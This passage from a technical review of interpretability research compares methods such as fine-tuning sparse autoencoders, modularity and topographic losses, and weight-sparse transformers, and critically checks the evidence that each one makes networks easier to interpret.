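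McDougall and colleagues later applied this technique to a few of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, adding a setting for the relative weight of the KL term, but they did not report separate results for those SAEs. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) found that the technique can also improve transcoders when they replace part of the model.

### A smaller gap with the same features, or with worse ones

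Closing the loss gap by fine-tuning the SAE did not reliably make its latents more useful. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from SAEBench on 15 million tokens and reran most of the benchmark's tests. ReLU SAEs improved substantially at sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less and roughly in the opposite direction, improving at removing spurious correlations but getting worse on RAVEL. Since Chanin advises against using the spurious correlation test, the gains for ReLU SAEs are probably the most meaningful results. ReLU SAEs also had more room to improve, because they start with shrinkage and larger reconstruction errors.

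SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several of the tests than SAEs trained mostly on reconstruction error, although their similar loss gaps show that they preserved the model's predictions about equally well. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may harm the SAE because it has to process text in order, without shuffling activations from different documents. Alternatively, these SAEs may learn features that are closer to what the model uses but harder for people to understand.

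A recent experiment on transcoders gives an even clearer example of how little a small gap can reveal. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, replaced the output of feed-forward layers in Gemma 3 4B with the contribution of only the most active neurons. At first this worked badly. The KL divergence was high, and the squared error exceeded the variance of the real output, so always guessing the average output would have been more accurate. They then trained a single linear map to correct the result:

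$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y ,$$

where $y$ is the output of the selected neurons. The KL divergence fell below that of trained transcoders, while the squared error remained much higher than theirs. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the squared error but not the KL divergence.

The correction did not change which neurons were selected or how readable they were. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that neurons already contain most of what matters for the model's predictions, and that some of what transcoders learn improves only the reconstruction. One linear map can therefore turn a poor score on this kind of measure into an excellent one without making the neurons more readable. Adapters in the layer after an SAE can learn much the same correction, so a method that fine-tunes the model may raise its score without making the SAE's features more readable.

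### A decorrelation penalty in preference tuning

An earlier method changed the activations during fine-tuning without using an SAE at all. In 2024, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, added a penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The new total was

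$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.0001\,\lVert ZZ^{T} - I\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each row of $Z$ contains the activations of one feed-forward layer on one input, scaled to length one. Each entry of $ZZ^T$ is the cosine similarity between the activations for two inputs. The identity matrix $I$ cancels the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself, so the penalty is the sum of the squared similarities between different inputs. It is zero when the activations for every pair of different inputs are at right angles.

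Yan and colleagues called low similarity between activations "feature decorrelation" and used it as a proxy for monosemanticity. They argued that in a linear toy model, overlap between activations matches the overlap between weights that Elhage and colleagues used to measure superposition. This argument depends on the assumption that different inputs share no features, which is rarely true of text.

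The measure can be high when neurons are monosemantic and zero when they are polysemantic. Suppose two inputs each activate ten neurons equally, every neuron represents one feature, and the inputs share five features. Their activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which the penalty would push towards zero although nothing is in superposition. In the earlier example of two polysemantic neurons with features along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the penalty is zero if one input contains only the first feature and the other only the second. More generally, rotating all the activations doesn't change any cosine similarity, so the measure can't show whether features line up with neurons.

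The other evidence for monosemanticity is also indirect. Yan and colleagues reported that activations became sparser, especially in deeper layers, but they measured sparsity by the variance across a layer's dimensions. Doubling every activation quadruples that variance without making any of them zero. They also listed the tokens that the most prominent neurons promote. In the last layer of a Llama 2 model trained on data about toxic language, these tokens included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". The list covers only the model trained with the penalty, so it doesn't show that ordinary DPO would have produced less coherent neurons.

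They did not fit SAEs to the tuned models. Fitting SAEs to them would be a good test, because a model tuned with DPO and one tuned with the penalty share the same pretraining and preference data.

The penalty did improve the results of preference tuning. GPT-3.5 judged whether answers met the criteria of three datasets, on toxicity, the reframing of negative thoughts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The penalty beat plain DPO for all three models on all three datasets, and it beat an L1 penalty on activations in eight of the nine cases. On toxicity, for example:

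| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56% | 58% | 57% |

Yan and colleagues see this as a reason to encourage monosemanticity. They also point out that DPO tends to overfit when it has few examples, and that their penalty slows the overfitting by keeping the activations for different inputs apart. Less overfitting could explain the better scores even if the neurons became no more monosemantic.

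## Modularity and locality losses

An ordinary weight penalty applies with the same strength to every connection. Modularity and locality losses vary the strength according to which neurons a connection joins. Researchers hope this will divide the network into parts they can study one at a time. Most of the evidence concerns circuits, small sets of neurons and connections that can produce a particular behavior. Evidence about SAEs is much scarcer and comes mainly from a 2026 study of vision transformers.

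### Brain-inspired modular training

The order of the neurons in a layer normally doesn't matter. Swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties. In a brain, position matters because long connections take up space and energy. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) imitates this constraint with a method called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT).

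They spread the neurons of each layer along a line of length $A$ and stack the layers a distance $y_*$ apart. If a weight $w$ connects a neuron at horizontal position $x$ to one at position $x'$ in the next layer, its length is $d = |x - x'| + y_*$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum d\,|w| ,$$

where the sum covers every connection, and a similar term covers the biases. With $A = 0$, all connections have the same length and this is an ordinary L1 penalty on weights. In the experiments on mathematical formulas, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1. A weight of 1 between two neurons in line with each other then adds 0.1 to the sum, while the same weight across the full width of a layer adds about 2.1.

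Gradient descent often leaves some long connections in place, because moving a computation to a better-placed neuron requires building up new weights there first. BIMT therefore also swaps neurons within each layer. Every 200 steps, it takes the neurons with the largest weights and swaps each with whichever neuron in its layer reduces the total penalty most, provided that a swap reduces it at all. These swaps don't change the function the network computes.

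The resulting networks are sparse enough to draw. When Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained one on two formulas that shared no inputs, it split into two separate halves, one for each formula. Another network learned addition modulo 59 and formed three branches. The branches looked like modules but depended on each other, since removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | BIMT |
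|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Nested formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Linear regression from an example in the input | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

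The paper describes the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for accuracy, but the losses, which were very low to begin with, rose by between 28% and a factor of 11.

The regression task is the most relevant to SAEs. A transformer with two layers and a width of 32 was given one example of $y = wx$ and had to apply the same $w$ to a new $x$. After BIMT it was easy to see which neurons were active, but no single neuron gave the value of $w$, because pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. An SAE learns fixed directions, so it could represent such a code poorly however short the connections are.

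All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop's processor within two hours. Liu, Gan and Tegmark were unsure whether the method would work on larger problems.

### Circuit discovery after BIMT

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether BIMT helps an algorithm find circuits. Nainani trained a small fully connected network on MNIST in five ways and looked for the neurons that detect circles and straight lines.

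To find the circle detectors, the algorithm takes an image of an 8 and an image of a 3, which look similar except that the 8 has closed loops. It runs the network on the 3, replaces one neuron's activation with its value for the 8, and records how close the output gets to that for the 8. The neurons that bring the output closest form the circuit. In the table below, a lower logit difference means the circuit reproduces the network's output scores better, and a sparsity of 1 would mean the circuit has no connections.

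| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 0.864 |
| L1 on weights | 2.34 | 1.38 | 0.955 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 0.963 |
| L1 priced by length | 1.80 | 1.47 | 0.982 |
| Full BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.986 |

Most of the improvement comes from the L1 penalty, which does not depend on location. For straight lines, full BIMT is no better than L1 alone, given the uncertainty of about 0.3 in each figure. It does look better for circles, but the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test images. There was only one network of each kind, so a second training run might rank the methods differently. The logit difference also isn't adjusted for the size of each network's outputs, so a penalty that shrinks the outputs could lower it without producing a better circuit.

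Nainani also concluded that BIMT speeds up circuit discovery. For circles, the search took 93.8 seconds instead of 95.4, a 1.7% reduction. But the BIMT network took 1.7% longer than the L1 network to classify images, although networks of the same size should take the same time. The reduction is therefore about as large as the unexplained variation in the timings. Swapping neurons made training much slower and required nearly 1.5 times as much memory.

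Nainani was most concerned about superposition, but did not test for it. With fewer connections, each remaining neuron might serve several unrelated functions, and a small circuit of such neurons would still be hard to understand.

### The clusterability loss

BIMT lets modules form wherever short connections are useful. The alternative is to choose the modules in advance and penalize connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) used an early version of this idea, a regularizer that made small fully connected networks easier to divide into clusters with little loss of accuracy.

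Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, introduced a simpler loss, and Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, refined it. They assign each input and output neuron of a weight matrix to one of $k$ clusters. The clusterability $C$ is the share of the squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster:

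$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \sum_{W} C(W) .$$

The second sum covers all the matrices the researcher wants to make modular. A score of 1 means no connections cross between clusters. If the $k$ clusters are equal in size and the weights are unrelated to them, the score is about $1/k$.

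Take a layer with two input neurons and two output neurons. The first cluster contains input 1 and output 1, and the second contains input 2 and output 2. The weights are:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 2 |

The weights within clusters are 3 and 2, so

$$C = \frac{3^2 + 2^2}{3^2 + (-1)^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{13}{15} \approx 0.87 .$$

Halving both weights between the clusters raises the score to 0.96, and removing them raises it to 1. The 2024 paper called its version the enmeshment loss and used the weights without squaring them. In this example, that gives a perfect score of $(3+2)/(3-1+1+2) = 1$ because the two weights between the clusters cancel out. Squaring the weights fixed this.

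Rescaling weights can also raise the score without changing the function a ReLU network computes. For example, we can triple all the weights leaving input 1 and make its activation a third as large, then triple all the weights entering output 1 and divide the weights leaving it by three. The matrix now contains 27, −3, 3 and 2, and its score has risen from 0.87 to 0.98. The scores of neighboring matrices may fall, which limits this effect when the loss covers several layers. Still, a high score doesn't prove that the connections between clusters are unimportant, and switching clusters off is a better way to test this.

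### Smaller circuits in image classifiers

Golechha and colleagues first looked for clusters in networks trained without the loss. Even with only two clusters, the best division they found in an image classifier scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random one. With the loss, the 2024 networks reached 0.99 and performed about as well as those trained without it.

How the clusters were chosen made little difference. In the 2025 paper, Golechha and colleagues cut each layer into equal blocks of adjacent neurons. This works because the order of the neurons is arbitrary when training starts, so the network can learn to fit any blocks.

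The image networks were small. The one for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, had a single convolutional layer with 16 channels, followed by fully connected layers of 64 neurons. Golechha and colleagues pruned connections for as long as the network could still recognize a given class, then counted the weights remaining in the circuit. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the network with four clusters. For MNIST, the average difference across the ten digits was about 38%.

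The clustered CIFAR-10 network reportedly had an accuracy above 95% for every class. A network this simple usually does far worse on images it wasn't trained on, so the figure is probably for training images. If so, it is weak evidence about whether the loss harms generalization.

Measuring circuit size by the number of weights also favors the clustered network. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections in a weight matrix run between clusters, and the loss pushes all of them towards zero. A circuit can then contain fewer weights even if it involves just as many neurons.

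In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) demonstrated this problem in a pruned vision transformer. Removing 70% of the weights doubled a measure of their modularity and left the circuits for individual classes with about a third as many weights. But those circuits included slightly more of the network's nodes, 15.8% instead of 15.0%. Understanding a circuit requires interpreting its nodes, so pruning had not made the circuits easier to understand. Zhang suspects that training with a modularity loss does more than pruning, because it shapes the computation while the network is still learning it. Counting circuit nodes in Golechha and colleagues' networks would test that.

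Circuits can also shrink without a modularity loss. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) alternated between removing connections and fine-tuning adapters in language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits were on average about eight times smaller than those a standard search found in the original models.

Smaller circuits would be more useful if each cluster also had a distinct function. Golechha and colleagues switched off all but one cluster at a time and found that single clusters could often recognize particular classes. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer. But they showed this only for the clustered network, and some groups of neurons in an ordinary network would also matter more for deer than for trucks. According to Zhang, a later version of the paper found that the clusters were no more specialized for classes than groups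 of neurons in an ordinary network.

### Clusterability in language models

Golechha and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It solved the task completely with every matrix fully clustered. Its embeddings had much the same structure as those of ordinary networks trained on this task, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm but arranged it differently.

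The language-model experiments fine-tuned existing models on Wikipedia text. In Pythia-70M, two passes over the data raised the score from 0.24 to 0.97 for four clusters and from 0.12 to 0.95 for eight. The GPT-2 small experiment increased clusterability in the feed-forward layers until the loss on the fine-tuning text began to rise, though the model may have lost abilities that Wikipedia doesn't test. The matrices that read from the residual stream could usually become more modular than those that write to it.

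They then ran GPT-2 small with only one of its four modules switched on and checked whether it still gave the correct answers it had given before. No single module was enough for about 30% of samples in the ordinary fine-tuned model, compared with about 1% in the modular model.

This is probably not specialization, because three of the modular model's four modules were often each sufficient alone. If the modules had specialized, only one would be sufficient. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned model relied less on these layers, since the residual stream carries information past a feed-forward layer even when the layer is off. Switching off all four modules at once would show how often the model depends on any of them.

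Golechha and colleagues (2025) also argue that modularity should help SAEs by shrinking their search space exponentially, but they trained no SAEs to check. Their reasoning is that the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a layer grows exponentially with its width, so several narrow modules have room for far fewer directions in total than one wide layer.

The argument concerns the number of features a layer could represent, which may differ from the number it does represent. If the model still needs the same features, the Welch bound forces more overlap within each module, as in the earlier example of a layer divided into four groups. An SAE becomes easier to fit only if the model drops some features or if features that tend to occur together end up in different modules. The clusterability loss doesn't reward separating features that occur together.

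### TopoLoss

In much of the brain's visual cortex, neighboring neurons respond to similar things. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, designed TopoLoss to give artificial networks the same kind of map. They arrange a layer's output neurons on a rectangular sheet. For each input $i$, the weights from that input to all the neurons then form an image $C_i$ on the sheet. Shrinking the image to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again gives a blurred copy $C'_i$. The loss rewards similarity between the two:

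$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = -\operatorname{mean}_i\, \cos(C_i, C'_i) ,$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two images have the same pattern.

An image that changes smoothly survives blurring, so neighboring neurons end up with similar weights.

Deb and colleagues applied the loss to image classifiers and to two language models with about 125 million parameters, GPT-Neo and NanoGPT. The language models scored about as well as ordinary ones on a grammar test. ResNet-18, an image classifier, lost 3% of its performance in one comparison and 25% at the strongest setting. In both kinds of model, activations varied along fewer dimensions when the map was smoother, as one would expect if neighboring units partly duplicate each other.

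They suggest that topography makes models more interpretable, but they tested neither circuits nor dictionaries. *Topoformer* (2025) produced topographic language models but reported that the dimensions along which they were organized were not easy to interpret.

### SAEs on topographic vision transformers

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, did fit SAEs to models trained this way. They call their regularizer TopoLoss and credit it to the TopoNets paper, but it has a different formula:

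$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \alpha \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbors}} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of weights entering unit $i$. The original loss depends only on the pattern of the weights, while this one also falls if all the weights shrink. Shrinkage doesn't seem to have been a problem here, since the weights were 27% larger on average with the strongest penalty than without it.

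The model was ViT-S, a vision transformer with 12 blocks and a width of 384. Ranka and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes, and applied the penalty to the output weights of every attention layer. They used three values of $\alpha$ with three random seeds each, which makes nine models. They measured three things:

- **Selectivity.** If a unit's activation is spread over the 100 classes with entropy $H$, its selectivity is $1 - H/\ln 100$. A unit that responds to one class scores 1, one that responds equally to ten classes scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 0.
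- **Causal effect.** For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that the class activated most and copied their activations from an image of that class into the run for an image of another class. They divided the resulting change in the output by the change from copying 16 random units.
- **SAE sparsity.** They trained an SAE on the output of the attention layer in block 6 and counted its active and dead latents.

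| | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Causal effect of the top 16 units, relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average distance between the top 16 units on the grid | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Selectivity of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| SAE L0 | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Dimensions needed for 95% of the variance | 167 | 158 | 142 |

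With the strongest penalty, the top units had a much larger relative effect, L0 fell by 11%, and the share of dead latents rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. Individual units did not become more selective. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty concentrates circuits in local groups of units without making individual units easier to interpret. They say the SAE results suggest less superposition, but they treat this with caution because accuracy also fell.

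### How strong is the circuit result?

The reported p-value for the causal effect is below 0.0001, but the test treats the 60 combinations of class and seed as independent. The 20 classes tested in each model share all its weights, and the penalty was applied to only three models at each strength. A test on the three seed averages gave a p-value of 0.082. The averages for $\alpha = 1$ were 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, all far above the ordinary models' average of 1.68. The effect is therefore probably real, but three seeds are too few to justify the reported confidence.

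It is less clear that the effect depends on location. The researchers chose the 16 units by how active they were, not by their position on the grid. With $\alpha = 1$, these units were only 6% closer together than in the ordinary models. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they were not reliably closer, yet their relative effect had already risen from 1.68 to 2.27. The label "topographic clusters" is therefore weakly supported.

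Redundancy might explain the result instead. If 16 units each change the output by 1, the total change is typically about 4 when their directions are random and 16 when they are the same. A penalty that makes units more alike could therefore align the effects of the most active units without increasing any single unit's influence. It could also make activations less evenly distributed, so that copying the most active units changes more of the network's activity. Copying random patches of neighboring units, and random units whose activations change by the same amount, would help distinguish these explanations.

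### The SAEs were probably not sparse

The SAE results have a more basic problem. Ranka and colleagues describe a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 32$, which can have at most 32 latents active on a token, but they report an average of more than 1,100.

They may have counted all the latents active anywhere in an image, which contains many tokens. More likely, the figures come from a different kind of SAE. The appendix describes a second set, trained with an L1 penalty, that had four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, or 1,536. Their L0 values were 1,304, 1,316 and 1,189 for the three penalty strengths, close to the main results and in the same order. The results for the study's smaller model also fit this explanation. That model has a width of 128, so an SAE of the same relative size would have 512 latents, and the reported L0 was about 445.

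If this explanation is right, about 83% of the latents were active on a typical token in the ordinary models and 74% in the models with the strongest penalty. Since 384 directions can span the layer, an SAE with more than 1,100 active latents can reconstruct it without finding any sparse structure. The fall in L0 would then provide almost no evidence about superposition.

The latents' low selectivity supports this reading. It averaged between 0.021 and 0.026 in the second set of SAEs, about a tenth of the units' selectivity, and no latent scored above 0.3. The latent and unit figures come from different sets of images, which may account for some of the difference. But an SAE is supposed to separate features that single units mix together, and these latents were apparently less selective than the units.

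The increase in dead latents isn't clearly an improvement either. Ranka and colleagues interpret it as a sign of more specialized representations, but it may only mean that the SAE made worse use of its dictionary. They also count a latent as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a thousand, which would include a working latent for a rare feature. Without a reconstruction error or a loss gap, we can't tell whether the SAEs with fewer active latents described the activations as well as the others.

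Differences in accuracy also confound any comparison of this kind. Across the nine models, accuracy accounts for 72% of the variance in L0. The models with the strongest penalty had 140 fewer active latents than the ordinary ones, but only 23 fewer on average than their accuracy would predict. This doesn't prove that lower accuracy caused the drop, because the three models with the strongest penalty were also the least accurate, and a linear fit to nine models can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of accuracy.

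The models with $\alpha = 0.1$ avoid this confound because they were as accurate as the ordinary ones. The causal effect of their top units rose, but L0 did not fall. A much fairer test of whether TopoLoss helps a dictionary would be to fit real TopK SAEs to these models and the ordinary ones and compare their loss gaps, which would take little compute.

### Why modules may not help an SAE

Circuit analysis identifies which connections in a network matter, and modularity makes this easier by letting the analyst ignore most of them at once. Dictionary learning instead decomposes activations into directions, and an SAE's training data contains only the activations, not the connections that produced them.

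A network with two modules of two neurons each, and no connections between the modules, has a clusterability of 1. Each module could still represent five features as a pentagon, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. A researcher studying how the network handles one feature could ignore the module that doesn't represent it, but would still have to separate five features in two dimensions, which is difficult for SAEs.

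An SAE can also fit a layer well when the layer's clusterability is low. Suppose each feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and we then rotate the layer's activations and adjust the neighboring weights to compensate. In a linear layer such as the residual stream, this can lower clusterability from 1 to about the level of chance without changing what the network computes or how well an SAE fits. BIMT's swaps can make a tangled diagram readable, but they only reorder the numbers in an SAE's input.

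A feature can appear in several modules even when the weights are modular. If "dog" matters for several later computations, the network can represent it in all four modules without increasing the clusterability loss, as long as each copy connects only to neurons in its own module. An SAE for the whole layer could treat the copies as one direction, but separate SAEs for each module would learn the same feature four times.

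Separate SAEs would at least need less compute. For a layer with $d$ dimensions, an SAE with eight times as many latents as dimensions has $16d^2$ weights. Four SAEs with the same ratio, each covering a quarter of the layer, have $4 \times 16(d/4)^2 = 4d^2$ weights in total, so they need about a quarter of the compute. This may be the most dependable benefit of modularity for dictionary learning, although it doesn't make the SAEs more accurate.

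Zhang's pruned vision transformers provide some direct evidence that modular weights need not produce better dictionaries. He trained a new SAE on each model and measured how well the SAE's latents distinguished images of one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.687, a copy fine-tuned without pruning 0.673, and the model with 70% of its weights removed 0.661, even though its weights were twice as modular.

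## Sparse weights and sparse attention

Limiting how many connections a network has, wherever they run, is a blunter method than adding a modularity or locality loss. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero. Leo Gao also led the 2024 work on GPT-4's SAE.

### Training with a fixed number of weights

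The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a width of 2,048, and they learned to predict Python code. Each training step has two parts. The optimizer first updates every weight as usual. The program then keeps the $K$ entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{TopK}\big(W + \Delta W\big).$$

The limit also covers token embeddings and biases. Every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero entries. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

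Weights at zero still receive gradients, so a removed connection can return, but only if a single update moves its weight past the smallest surviving one. That is hard once the surviving weights have grown, which may be why it helped to start $K$ at the full size of the matrix and lower it steadily over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues also tried a differentiable penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

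Unlike standard models, the finished models keep only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads, computes or writes, and a separate table adds scores based on which token tends to follow which.

### Finding and counting circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. The nodes in this search are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them.

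Each node has a number that switches it on if positive and off if negative, and a node that is off is held at its average activation. The search adjusts these numbers to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense ones. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Removing these circuits' nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

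A circuit can have far fewer edges without having far fewer nodes, as with Zhang's pruned vision transformers. A dense circuit with 144 edges, 16 times as many as the circuit for strings, needs only 24 nodes if 12 of them each connect to all of the other 12.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and counted nodes. On two of three tasks, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense one for the same task loss. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models needed fewer nodes, and the difference was smaller.

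Drori also found that the search can produce circuits the full model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". In another test, every training prompt named a man and a woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun from either name. Many circuits used the wrong name and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts.

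Normalization is part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up whatever is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Circuits became much larger when Drori froze the normalization. Zhang found that this effect can also bias comparisons, making circuits in pruned vision transformers look smaller than those in dense ones. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not the sparse models, but the 16-fold figure depends on that search.

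In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test whether single weights have an explanation that holds across the whole training distribution, without first choosing a task. They do this with an automated pipeline built on a language model.

### Width and compute

In a model of fixed width, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues widened the layers and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, circuits became smaller and the loss fell. With the total number of nonzero weights fixed, doubling the width halves the average number per neuron and quadruples the number of possible connections.

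More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made circuits larger. A comparison that doesn't match models on loss could therefore favor a sparse model just because it is undertrained.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. That is equivalent to losing 99% to 99.9% of the training compute, compared with about 30% for the L1 penalty on activations in Cetin and colleagues' model. Part of the reason is that an H100 processor multiplies dense blocks of numbers about 16 times faster than it does other arithmetic, and scattered weights don't form dense blocks. Training also calculates a gradient for every weight, including those at zero. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models, and they had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero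 weights.

### Sparser weights, sparser activations

One side result matters more for dictionaries than the circuits do. As Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, activations in the residual stream became sparser too. Activations in the stream are rarely exactly zero, so they measured sparsity by kurtosis, which for values with an average of zero is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[x^2]\big)^2}.$$

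Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3. A channel that is zero 90% of the time and normally distributed otherwise has a kurtosis of 30.

A plausible explanation is that a neuron with only a few weights can read a feature well only if the feature is concentrated in a few channels. In an ordinary model, a feature's direction can have an entry in all 2,048 channels, because a neuron that reads it can use 2,048 weights. A neuron with sparse weights also writes to only a few channels, so a token that activates few neurons leaves most channels close to zero.

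Concentrating features doesn't reduce interference by itself. Suppose each feature occupies four channels, chosen at random, with equal strengths and random signs. About one pair of features in 128 shares a channel, and those pairs usually overlap by 1/4. The average squared overlap is then

$$\frac{1}{128}\times\frac{1}{16} = \frac{1}{2048},$$

which is the same as for random directions that use every channel. But more than 99% of pairs now don't interfere at all, and training can influence which features share a channel. An SAE would benefit if the features that share channels rarely occur together.

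Kurtosis can't show whether this happened, because it depends on the choice of axes, while an SAE's fit doesn't. The increase could come merely from features lining up with channels, or from fewer features being active at once, which would help an SAE. Sparser models of the same size also predict less well, so they may simply represent fewer features.

No one appears to have published SAEs fitted to weight-sparse transformers, although OpenAI has released the weights of its sparse models. The closest evidence comes from ordinary models that researchers pruned after training. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed up to 60% of the weights from three language models, without retraining them, and fitted new TopK SAEs. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance the SAE left unexplained fell from 0.367 to 0.241, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to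 about 111,000, so the SAE was reconstructing the activations of a model that no longer worked. Removing the smallest half of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B raised unexplained variance from 0.356 to 0.487 and perplexity from 18 to 2,583.

Borobia and colleagues also report that rare latents survive pruning better than frequent ones, which would ease the worry that sparsity removes rare features first. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a close match in the pruned model's SAE, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

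The random seed is a more likely explanation. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on fewer than 4% of latents, while SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models often matched on more than half. The SAEs for the original and pruned models apparently shared a seed. Latents that rarely activate receive few updates during training, so they would stay near their shared starting point however pruning changed the model.

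### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also used sparse training to study an existing dense model. They train a sparse model beside it and connect the two with a bridge before every attention and feed-forward layer. At position $i$, an encoder $f_i$, which is a linear map followed by TopK, translates the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$, and a linear decoder $g_i$ translates them back. Each bridge is therefore an SAE whose latents are the channels of the sparse model's residual stream. These latents have to reconstruct the dense model's activations, as in an ordinary SAE, and also work as the activations of a language model with very few connections.

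Training adds three terms to the sparse model's next-token loss. The first makes the translations accurate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big),$$

where NMSE is the normalized squared error. The other two involve switching models partway through:

$$\mathcal{L}_{d\to s} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s\to d} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big).$$

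Here $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the parts of the sparse and dense models from position $i$ onwards, and $y^d$ is the dense model's prediction. In the left term, the dense model runs up to position $i$ and the sparse model runs from there. In the right term, the order is reversed. A model with four blocks has eight attention and feed-forward layers, so there are 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense layers, but these losses cover only the mixtures that switch between models once.

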